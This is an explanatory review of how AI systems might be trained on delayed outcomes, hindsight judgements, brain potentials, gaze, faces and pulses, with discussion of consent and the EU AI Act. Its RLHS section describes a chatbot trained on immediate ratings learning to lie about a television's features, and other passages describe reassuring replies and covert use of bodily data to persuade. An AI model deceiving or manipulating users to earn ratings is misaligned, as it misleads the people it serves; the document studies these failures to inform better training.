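Suppose someone asks a chatbot every few days whether a person they are dating has lost interest, and the chatbot keeps answering that the person is probably just busy. Anderson and colleagues use this example because no single reply is wrong. The harm comes from weeks of reassurance that delay an honest look at the situation. If the user later says "I wish I'd seen it sooner", the developer can't tell which of perhaps forty replies to change, just as with a morning verdict on hundreds of clips. The user's friends, work and luck also affected the outcome. Machine-learning researchers call this difficulty the credit-assignment problem.

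Of the three ways Anderson and colleagues describe to get a usable signal, the easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. The hardest is to compare entire conversations and reward those that ended in less regret, which requires collecting outcomes over a long time.

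Between these is a model that reads a conversation so far and forecasts how it will turn out. The developer can then reward each reply by the change in the forecast:

reward for a reply = forecast after the reply − forecast before it

Imagine a conversation with three replies. The forecast probability that the user will report no regret is 0.5 at the start, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 after each reply. The replies earn +0.1, −0.3 and +0.1, so most of the blame falls on the middle one. When the follow-up arrives, the developer scores it 1 for no regret and 0 for regret, and adds that score minus the last forecast of 0.4. The total is then

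0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 + (outcome − 0.4) = outcome − 0.5

The intermediate forecasts cancel out, leaving only the real outcome and the starting forecast, which the assistant couldn't influence. Even a poor forecasting model therefore doesn't change the goal of training, though it may slow learning. Anderson and colleagues cite this technique, known as potential-based shaping, and stress that it doesn't help decide what counts as a good outcome.

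It also depends on the user answering the follow-up. If the user never answers and the developer uses the last forecast in place of the outcome, the total becomes 0.4 − 0.5, and the assistant gets more reward for conversations that the forecasting model scores highly. Since most people ignore surveys, developers will often be tempted to make this substitution.

### Advice that people followed

A randomised trial shows that reported wellbeing may give AI systems little to learn from. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), work done for the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests instead. About 95% returned for a second survey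 two to three weeks later.

By the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. Yet on a wellbeing score that combined several standard questionnaires, the personal-problem group scored slightly lower than the hobby group straight after the conversation (by 0.09). At the follow-up, the two groups scored about the same (a difference of 0.02, well within the margin of error).

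Most people acted on the advice, so it would look successful if judged by behavior alone. One of the survey questions would have given the same impression. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, but the gap was just as large for suggestions about hobbies. An assistant trained on that question might learn to give advice that people are likely to follow, whether or not it helps them. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people who follow advice may differ from the start, for example by being readier to change, and that some may report what they think the researchers expect.

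Anderson and colleagues cite the trial in support of their wellbeing mode. The trial shows that widely used advice can fail to improve wellbeing, but not that different training would do better. The researchers varied whether the chatbot suggested specific actions, whether its instructions drew on psychological therapy and whether it had personal information about the user. Only personal information made a difference to wellbeing at the follow-up, by 0.05, and people whose chatbot had it still did no better than the hobby group. If versions of a chatbot differ this little in their effects, a training algorithm can learn very little from the follow-up answers.

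A single 20-minute conversation may not affect anyone's wellbeing much. Months of use might improve or harm it, but the trial can't show this. The trial also had no group that went without the chatbot, so it only compares one kind of conversation with another. The researchers used a filter to block potentially harmful replies, but it rarely blocked any.

### Judging with hindsight

Sometimes a developer can ask for a better-informed judgement without waiting weeks. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the fact that a person who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the models on sale has it. Let a suitable purchase be worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot lies and makes the shopper 90% sure that a television has 8K, the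 shopper expects

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

and rates the chatbot accordingly. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and expects 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the lie. Once the shopper learns what they bought, the lie is worth −1 and the truth is still worth 0.

Real customers would have to buy bad televisions to supply such ratings, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. A language model predicts what the shopper would do and what would follow, and the evaluator sees this prediction before judging. The simulation can be wrong, but even if it mistakenly shows the television having 8K one time in ten, the lie is worth −0.8 on average, which is still worse than honesty. The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because its claims don't affect what the simulation shows about the television.

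Liang and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator during training and tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned a chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
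|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Answers to a single later question differed clearly between the two. However, the participants were shopping to meet requirements that the researchers had given them, and the evaluator could look up the correct choice for every purchase.

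The results of personal advice are usually harder to simulate than those of buying a television. To simulate what happens after a chatbot tells someone to confront their sister, a model would have to predict how the sister reacts, how the family takes sides and how the user feels about it months later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. If a simulated television has a wrong entry in its list of features, the developer can correct it. If the simulator wrongly predicts that confrontations generally end well, the assistant will learn to recommend them, and the developer will discover the error only by asking real people what happened.

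The viewer's evening is an easier case, because the outcome is known by the next morning, when the app can ask about it. A developer could collect a few thousand of these answers, train a model to predict them from the previous night's viewing, and either show the predictions to evaluators or use them directly in the ranking. Either use would push the recommender toward ending some evenings early.

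## Error-related brain potentials as a training signal

An error-related potential (ErrP) is the brain's brief electrical reaction to a noticed error. It happens whether or not the person means to respond, unlike answers to satisfaction surveys and follow-up questions, which most people ignore. A developer could have someone wear electrodes while watching a machine, and give the machine less reward for any action that sets off an ErrP.

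### From a noticed error to a probability

The brain's response to an error is over within about half a second. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe a dip in voltage 80 to 300 milliseconds after the error and a rise at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The timing depends on the task. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, put the dip at about 80 milliseconds when people make an error themselves, and at 200 to 300 milliseconds when they learn from feedback that something went wrong.

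Researchers record ErrPs with electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp measure the combined electrical activity of many brain cells. EEG can time a change in brain activity to within milliseconds but locates it only roughly. The dip and rise are clear when researchers average many reactions, but other brain activity, blinks and electrical noise can hide them in a single reaction. A machine that learns from each of its moves can't use an average, so it needs a decoder that can classify each reaction separately.

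Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, built a fairly simple decoder. They removed frequencies outside 1 to 20 hertz, corrected for eye movements, and extracted the stretch of recording after each event. For each of 27 electrodes, they averaged the voltage in each of nine overlapping 0.1-second windows, which gave 243 numbers per event. The decoder multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the event an error if the total passes a threshold. It learns the weights from events the researchers have already labelled.

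Other decoders produce a probability. A neural network can give each recording one score for "error" and one for "no error", then use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between the scores into p(ErrP), the probability that the recording contains an error-related potential.

### A robot arm and borrowed recordings

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this probability into a reward:

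r = 1 − p(ErrP)

If the decoder is 90% sure that it has found an ErrP, the machine gets 0.1, and if it is only 20% sure, the machine gets 0.8. Kim and colleagues combined this with ordinary task rewards, which paid for success and penalised collisions, and gave the brain-based part an adjustable weight. In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, the same group spelled out a slightly different mixture:

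total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p(ErrP))

Using 0.5 − p instead of 1 − p lowers the reward by the same amount at every step. This doesn't change which moves earn the most reward if every attempt lasts equally long, as in the first experiment. If finishing the task ended the attempt, however, 1 − p would reward the machine for taking longer.

In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can from a cluttered table and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Kim and colleagues compared three rewards. The sparse reward depended only on success and collisions. The hand-designed reward also rewarded the arm for staying close to an ideal path. The third combined task rewards with decoded brain recordings from 12 people, and the researchers trained the arm five times for each person. The table gives the share of test attempts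 that succeeded at different stages of training.

| Reward used in training | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| With decoded ErrPs | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Hand-designed | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.4 for the two successful methods late in training. The decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, and the arm often learned even from the less accurate decoders. Each decoder was trained on the other people's recordings, so a new user might not need a calibration session.

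None of the 12 people saw this arm, because Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, in which people sat in front of a small humanoid robot or a cursor on a screen. A square appeared to the left, to the right or above, the participant pressed the matching arrow key, and the robot's head (or the cursor) moved towards the square or away from it. The "errors" in these recordings are movements in the wrong direction, which software triggered at random in 20% of trials in some blocks and 50% in others.

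To train the arm, Kim and colleagues had to pair each of its moves with one of these previously recorded reactions. Their first paper describes feeding "time-aligned" stretches of recording to the decoder, and the follow-up describes streaming them in sequence, but neither gives a rule for which recording went with which move. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a longer account of the first experiment, doesn't give one either.

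If the software played the recordings in order regardless of the arm's moves, the reward was unrelated to those moves and couldn't have taught the arm which ones were good. If it played an "error" recording whenever the simulator counted a move as bad, the arm learned from the researchers' own definition of a bad move, with the decoder's mistakes added as noise. The results fit the second explanation better, since a noisy copy of a hand-designed reward should work somewhat less well than the original. The reward did not come from people's judgement of the arm in either case.

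The arm took longer paths with decoded ErrPs than with the hand-designed reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because people like a robot to keep well clear of obstacles. But the participants were watching a head turn, so they can't have communicated a wish for the arm to keep clear of a cereal box. On the second explanation, the experiment shows that a learning algorithm can cope with a reward as noisy as an ErrP decoder's output. A developer would need to know this before trying the method on real watchers.

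Errors made up about a third of Ehrlich and Cheng's trials, so a decoder that never detected any would still be right about two-thirds of the time. Their decoder did better. With the robot, it detected 66% of the errors and recognized 71% of the correct moves as correct, for an overall accuracy of 69%. With the cursor, overall accuracy was 91%. But when they trained it on the cursor and used it on the robot, it detected only 35% of the errors, and they advise against moving a decoder to a new task without recalibrating it. A decoder trained on head turns might do no better with someone who was watching the arm.

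The follow-up used a similar task, longer training and several values of α. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without decoded ErrPs, 37% with α at 0.3 and 14% with α at 0.5. The researchers think a heavy weight amplifies the noise in the signal. In the first experiment, however, the heaviest weight they tried (0.7) had worked best. Results varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance.

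### Reactions to the learner's own moves

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, avoided the pairing problem by recording people's reactions to the moves the researchers wanted to judge. Five people watched a program play three simple games, with one move every 1.5 seconds. The EEG decoder scored a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct move 89% of the time in a maze, 83% in a game of catching eggs and 77% in a cursor-and-target game, compared with 50% for guessing.

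Training a decoder on a game requires knowing which moves are wrong, and if that is already known, the program has little left to learn from people. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a decoder on the egg game, where the right move is obvious, and used it on the maze. It still scored 81%, while one trained on the cursor game scored only 69%. These results are more encouraging than Ehrlich and Cheng's, perhaps because all three games show small shapes moving on a grid.

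The watchers saw 10 or 20 complete games before the program began to learn. From their decoded reactions, Xu and colleagues estimated which moves each watcher thought were right, and turned this estimate into an extra reward. After n practice games, its weight was

3 × exp(−n/80)

The weight starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and is below 0.1 after 280. By then the program learns almost entirely from winning and losing. The ErrPs mainly guide its early learning, so a decoding mistake can misdirect it at first but has little influence on its final objective.

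With this help, the program learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as it did alone. It needed an average of about 506 reactions per watcher, compared with 2,070 for a version that used a reaction at every step of training. At 1.5 seconds a move, each person would need to watch for about 13 minutes instead of 52.

Xu and colleagues also tested button presses, asking online workers to label moves in a maze with two keys at the same pace of 1.5 seconds per move. Those who labelled at least half the moves correctly marked 74% of the right moves and 53% of the wrong ones. For 12 people wearing electrodes, the decoder correctly identified 70% and 73%, respectively. The decoder therefore did much better on wrong moves and slightly worse on right ones, though the comparison is between paid strangers at home and volunteers in a laboratory. Most of the workers said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds or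 more per move, and someone watching a 20-second clip would have plenty of time to press a button.

In some studies, the machine responds to error signals while the person is watching. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, a robot sorting objects changes its choice when the decoder detects an error-related potential (ErrP) from an observer. Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies of ErrPs in people working with robots, all in laboratories, with detection accuracies from 54% to 87%. In one of these, a humanoid robot looked at one of three objects and a person had to guess which. The system used ErrPs to adjust the robot's gaze, and correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 rounds. The people were also learning to read the robot, which may explain part of that gain.

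A more recent study is closer to the products in which most preference learners are used. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people as they each judged 130 AI-generated images. Their decoder estimates satisfaction in general rather than detecting only an ErrP, and its output matched people's stated verdicts about 81% of the time. In the full system, if the decoder estimates a probability below 0.5 that a person is satisfied with an image, a language model rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again. Zhang and colleagues report that users' stated satisfaction rose on average.

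The decoder shows only whether the person is satisfied, so the language model has to guess what to change. Zhang and colleagues also discarded trials in which people gave different verdicts when asked twice, so the 81% applies only to consistent verdicts. They designed the system for people who can't easily speak or type, for example because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away movement. But the decoder learned from the two seconds just before participants pressed a button. Someone who can't press one would need another way to mark the moment of judgement.

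### Rare errors and false alarms

How much to trust a decoder's alarms depends on both its accuracy and how common errors are. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 moves, of which 100 are errors, and the decoder is right 80% of the time about both errors and correct moves. It detects 80 of the errors but also sounds the alarm at 180 of the 900 correct moves. Only 80 of the 260 alarms, or 31%, signal actual errors.

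| Share of moves that are errors | Share of alarms that are real, one reading | Share of alarms that are real, majority of five independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 35% | 68% | 90% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% |

In most of the robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the researchers programmed mistakes into 20% to 35% of trials. A good machine makes far fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the decoder's error detections would be false, and that share would grow as training improved the machine. The decoder's probabilities need correcting for the same reason. If it learned from equal numbers of errors and correct moves, as Ehrlich and Cheng's did, an output of 0.8 corresponds to only a 0.31 probability of error when one move in ten is an error.

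How much these false alarms matter depends on how the developer uses the alarms. If a robot stopped at every alarm, more than two-thirds of its stops would be unnecessary, but a training algorithm can average over many attempts. If each alarm subtracts one point, an error loses 0.8 points on average and a correct move loses 0.2, however rare errors are. With enough repetition, the algorithm can still tell them apart.

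Combining several readings of each move also helps. If each reading is right 80% of the time and the readings are independent, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

Five readings from one person aren't independent, however. In Xu and colleagues' maze, the decoder's accuracy varied about twice as much from one error to another as it did between correct moves, which suggests that some errors regularly provoke a weak reaction. If a decoder always detects four of five equally common kinds of error and never detects the fifth, it detects 80% of errors, and showing the same person each move five times won't raise that figure. Using five different people would help with differences between individuals, such as the one person out of 12 for whom the decoder correctly classified only 60% of errors and 56% of correct moves. But it wouldn't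 help with errors that hardly anyone reacts to.

Repeated viewing may also weaken the ErrP. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants grew bored during the second half of a maze task and their ErrPs shrank. In another, doing difficult mental arithmetic during the task had a similar effect. Under the formula r = 1 − p(ErrP), a machine would then receive a higher reward because the person watching it was bored or distracted.

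### What sets off an ErrP

In these experiments, people knew what the machine was supposed to do, so a move that surprised them was usually a mistake. Outside the laboratory, an ErrP shows only that something didn't go as the person expected. In one study in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues, people who guided a robot arm by hand preferred the control method that made the arm more predictable, and that method also produced weaker ErrPs. Being predictable is a large part of behaving well for a machine that shares a workspace with people, but less so for a recommender. A viewer who has been watching comedy clips might be startled by a choir and love it. Similarly, a chess program that sacrifices its queen to win in six moves could appear to have blundered.

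Errors are also hard to separate from surprises in the recordings. The rise in an ErrP overlaps with the P300, a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after an event. Poole and Lee associate the P300 with surprise and attention, and it tends to be larger for rarer events. They warn that a peak at a given moment doesn't correspond to a single mental process, because several responses happen at once. When mistakes make up only a quarter of the trials, a decoder may partly learn to detect rare events. Ehrlich and Cheng reduced this problem by making the robot or cursor go wrong half the time in some blocks.

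A harm that nobody notices triggers no ErrP. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the reader believes it, the reader's brain shows no sign of an error and the chatbot receives nearly the full reward. Someone who watches videos for two hours at night may find every clip just as expected and regret the time only the next morning, many hours after any ErrP could have occurred.

Ehrlich and Cheng leave open whether their results would extend to actions whose correctness depends on a person's own interpretation, as it does with most recommendations and advice. They also proposed a more modest use than training, which was to mark the moments when a robot's behaviour struck someone as wrong, without interrupting to ask questions, so that the robot's designers could look into them afterwards. When the ErrP is used as a check in this way, a false alarm or a pleasant surprise takes up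 a few minutes of the designers' time, whereas in training it would teach the robot to avoid something harmless.

### Training foundation models on brain activity

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using brain recordings to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, reasons that voluntary actions originate in the brain, so a rating reflects only part of what happened in the rater's brain. A recording might capture more of this, such as how confident the rater was, how much effort the judgement took and which alternatives they considered.

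For preference training, Donoso suggests adding a term to the usual objective:

average of [ r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) ]

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. The reward model r is trained on ordinary ratings, and B is a number computed from activity in brain regions that researchers associate with value. The last term is the usual penalty on the new model π for differing from the original model π₀. α and β are the weights on the brain signal and the penalty. As with ratings, only a limited set of recordings would be available, so a second model would have to predict most values of B.

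Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.0 and another 0.8, while the brain signal is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Ignoring the penalty, the two answers tie when α is 0.5. If α is higher, training favours the second answer, which raters liked less. A developer who sets α that high needs a good reason to trust the brain signal over the ratings.

Donoso argues that valuation signals could "extend far beyond the preference ratings" now in use, and that some of them arise automatically, which gives them a degree of objectivity. The second point has some force, since a rater who praises an answer because it sounds virtuous would find it harder to produce the matching brain activity than the praise. But a signal that is hard to fake can still measure something other than how good the rater finds the answer.

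Donoso's own survey of the research shows how easily that could happen. Studies link the ventral striatum, one of the proposed regions, to expected reward, but also to effort, novelty seeking and confirming a rule during reasoning. Another, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, seems to track the value of objects and actions, as well as people's confidence in the rule they are following. Extra activity in these regions could mean that the rater likes the answer, finds it novel, or feels sure they understood the rating instructions.

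The difficulty is that experiments usually run in the other direction. They give people something to value and find that a region becomes active, but a developer who sees the activity needs to know whether the person valued anything. Suppose that a region is active for 80% of the answers a rater values and for 40% of the others, and that the rater values half of all answers. Then

P(valued | active) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

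A third of the active readings would come from answers the rater didn't value. If the region were active for only 5% of those answers, the share of active readings that came from valued answers would rise from two-thirds to 94%, so the inference depends on how rarely the region responds to anything else. Donoso concedes that inferring a mental process from an active region is "not straightforward", but considers it a valid approach that researchers can test and improve. Recording several regions at once might help to separate value from novelty or effort, if these produce different patterns.

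A more basic problem is that a decoder needs labels to train on. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the button people pressed to say whether they were satisfied, so a perfect version of their decoder would only reproduce the button press. Donoso cites their work as possible early evidence for using brain signals in alignment. It shows that EEG carries information about satisfaction, but agreement with ratings can't show that a signal contains information the ratings lack. When the decoder's output differs from a rating, training treats the difference as the decoder's error.

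To support the larger claim, researchers would need to test whether ratings and brain data together predict outcomes, such as what raters later choose or whether they regret following an answer, better than ratings alone. Adding brain scans to ratings didn't improve Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson's forecasts of individual crowdfunding decisions. Other signals might do better, but Donoso's paper is theoretical and reports no such test.

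Donoso also takes up the suggestion that brain data are worth having when they cost less than behavioural data or supply something that behaviour can't. Brain data from people with advanced ALS who can't speak or type may well meet the second condition. Data from a paid rater at a keyboard probably don't, because a developer can add a question to the form asking how confident the rater is.

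## Gaze, facial expression and bodily signals, and consent to their use

Most laptops have a webcam, any website can record where the mouse pointer goes, and watches and headsets can measure a pulse. Brain recordings are less practical because few people would wear electrodes to use a chatbot. These signals also need labels, as brain recordings do, before a developer can use them as training data. The labels usually come from people's own ratings or from a task whose aim is already known.

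### Mouse movements and gaze

Only 1% to 3% of chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to figures cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether mouse and gaze data could make up for the missing feedback. Its dataset contains 1,336 tasks by 59 paid online workers. In each task, a worker picked a topic from Wikipedia, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and judged the answers. In 695 tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. Software logged the pointer's position and estimated from the webcam where the worker was looking, about ten times a second.

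The researchers turned these logs into measures such as how long someone spent on each answer and how far down they read. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the stated preference from these measures and the lengths of the texts. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

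| Data used | Preferences predicted correctly | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Workers' stated preferences | (not a prediction) | 0.11 |

The 64% accuracy is probably a little high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the tasks on which they later tested the model. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Some measures also cover the moments when workers were marking their preference, so they may partly record the act of answering.

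The gains in the last column each have a standard error of about 0.05, so only the 0.35 gain clearly stands out. Leaving out gaze made the predictions slightly worse but the trained models better, perhaps because webcam gaze data is noisy. Surprisingly, predicted preferences trained a model better than the preferences themselves, probably because the training method gave more weight to confident predictions and the workers hadn't said how confident they were. In a small check with 30 prompts, human raters also thought training on mouse and gaze data had improved one model's answers, but they didn't judge the version trained without gaze.

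Mouse data worked well mainly because people have to scroll through long answers, so the pointer follows their reading. With short answers, pointer movement is only weakly related to reading, and gaze helps more. Chang and colleagues found that people tend to finish the answers they like. Mouse data is therefore close to watch time for text, and it has the same weakness, since a reader may linger over an answer because it is good or because it is confusing.

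The study shows that these signals help predict a stated preference. A company could use them to estimate what the silent 97% would have said, but only about answers that someone has already read. It would therefore have to show users new answers in every round of training. The study doesn't show that mouse or gaze data reveal wellbeing, because its model learned only to reproduce the workers' verdicts. A soothing but false answer would count as a success if someone read it to the end and preferred it.

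Gaze can also indicate how sure people are. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, had 30 people choose one image from each of 60 pairs while a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the last second before choosing, people looked increasingly at the image they were about to choose. The last place they looked predicted the choice 76% of the time, but by then the choice was almost made. Other gaze measures predicted it 68% of the time.

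People who were unsure looked back and forth between the images more often. Counting these switches correctly identified whether people had said they were confident in a choice 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "uncertain". A developer could use the count to give less weight to uncertain choices, though asking raters how confident they are would be cheaper.

Other researchers put gaze into the reward model itself. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) treated attention as spread around the point where a reader is looking, and their reward model predicted preferences better than a baseline. Some earlier projects used gaze generated by a model instead of recordings. Generated gaze may help a reward model learn how people read, but it contains no information about a particular reader.

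### Faces and pulses as rewards

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to teach a machine a whole task from people's involuntary reactions. They filmed 17 participants watching a simulated taxi, which gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew which events the participants should welcome. The participants knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but not that a machine might learn from them. A neural network then learned to estimate from their facial and head movements which of the three rewards had just occurred.

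The reactions were hard to interpret. Six of the researchers watched the recordings without knowing what the objects on the screen were and tried to rank the objects by reward. Only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on recordings of the same 17 people that weren't used to train it. In a live test with ten new watchers, the taxi scored better than random driving in nine sessions, and in seven the rewards the network rated most likely would have led to the best driving. An adapted version put a robot's attempts to sort rubbish in roughly the right order once the researchers averaged the watchers' reactions. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) later applied the same first step to brain activity.

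McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used a reaction that people can hardly produce at will. When someone is frightened, the body diverts blood away from the fingers, and a sensor there records a smaller pulse. Four people drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each while wearing such a sensor. A network learned to predict the size of the pulse from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values meant stress. A second system then learned to drive with the reward

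λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

Suppose that speeding past a wall earns a task reward of 0.9 with a predicted pulse of 0.2, and that slowing down earns 0.5 with a predicted pulse of 0.8. If λ is 0.25, speeding scores 0.38 and slowing down scores 0.73. If λ is 0.9, speeding scores 0.83 and slowing down scores 0.53.

With λ around 0.25, the car learned faster than with the task reward alone, because the predicted pulse shrank before a crash, which gave a warning. When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. The predicted pulse also worked better than a reward for keeping away from walls, which suggests that the network had learned about more than distance. Nobody had to wear a sensor while the car was learning. McDuff and Kapoor later worked with another researcher on a system that explored by seeking situations likely to make people smile.

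### What a racing pulse or a smile means

In a maze, a sign of arousal usually means danger, but on a roller coaster it may mean fear, delight or both. If a viewer's feelings about a clip run from −10 for terror to 10 for joy, and a sensor records only their strength, a reading of 8 could mean either −8 or 8, and repeated readings would not distinguish them. A recommender trained to reduce arousal would avoid thrillers as well as distressing clips, and one trained to increase it would favour both.

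McDuff and Kapoor claim only that their signal marks situations associated with high arousal. Donoso suggests adding heart rate, sweating, eye movements and facial muscle activity to brain recordings as evidence of a rater's wellbeing, surprise, stress, attention, conflict or effort. A fast pulse is compatible with most of these states, but several signals together might distinguish some of them.

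Facial expression might show whether the excitement is pleasant, but psychologists disagree about how far it does. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but usually show anger in some other way. People also scowl when they aren't angry, such as when they are concentrating. Expressions also varied with culture and situation. The researchers concluded that software may be able to detect a scowl but can't tell from the scowl alone that someone is angry.

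Alan Cowen and other psychologists replied that the debate had focused too narrowly on a few emotions and stereotyped faces, and that richer expressions convey more. In 2021 Cowen and colleagues reported that, in six million online videos from 144 countries, 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. Barrett objected that their software had learned to label expressions from human judgements, so the result showed how observers classify faces rather than what the people in the videos felt.

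A developer can accept both findings, because expressions may follow the same broad patterns worldwide and still be a poor guide to one viewer's feelings about one clip. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They related facial movements directly to rewards, without naming emotions, in a setting where they knew what people wanted. Barrett's criticism applies more to a ready-made "happiness detector" than to that approach. But when a viewer watches videos at home, nobody has fixed the reward in advance, so the developer must go back to asking the viewer.

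### Honesty and control

People can ignore a survey more easily than they can stop their pupils from widening in front of a running camera. Supporters see this as an advantage because people have less chance to polish their reactions than their answers. Cui and colleagues add that reacting takes no effort. Critics reply that people lose control over what they reveal. A viewer might be willing to tell an app that a film was dull, but not that an advert for a debt counsellor made them anxious. Involuntary reactions are also only partly comparable to honest survey answers, because someone who answers a survey honestly has decided to answer it.

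Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record people's reactions to adverts or political messages without consent, infer their beliefs and make the messages more persuasive. They also expect that people who know a machine is learning from their faces may deliberately exaggerate their expressions. Asking for consent may therefore make facial data less spontaneous. A developer could avoid this by not telling people, but that would be unfair to the people recorded.

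An experiment with 24 people shows why consent to a sensor isn't enough. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had each person wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupils, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. The participants learned this only halfway through the experiment. Before that, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 cases with the data and 12 of 46 without.

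Wei and colleagues removed the bodily data together with the instructions to use it, so the data may not have caused the whole difference. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data. After the disclosure, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, though the later conversations might have differed anyway. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Wei and colleagues want systems to show when they are using bodily data, keep a log for auditors and let people switch the adaptation off without losing the service. Switching it off would remove both the data and the instructions to use it.

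Collecting mouse data requires no extra sensor that people could refuse. Chang and colleagues asked their workers for consent, but they worry that their results will encourage companies to track people without it.

### Which uses the law stops

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data is data about a person's body or behaviour. Recital 18 counts satisfaction and amusement as emotions, but not pain or fatigue. Software may detect a smile as long as nobody uses the smile to infer an emotion. Recital 44 justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may find it hard to refuse.

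A company's customers get less protection. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, by the law firm CMS, lists call centres that track their customers' emotions among the uses the Commission places outside the ban. Where the Act allows emotion recognition, Article 50 requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines count inferring emotions from the way someone types as emotion recognition, so inferring them from mouse movements might count as well.

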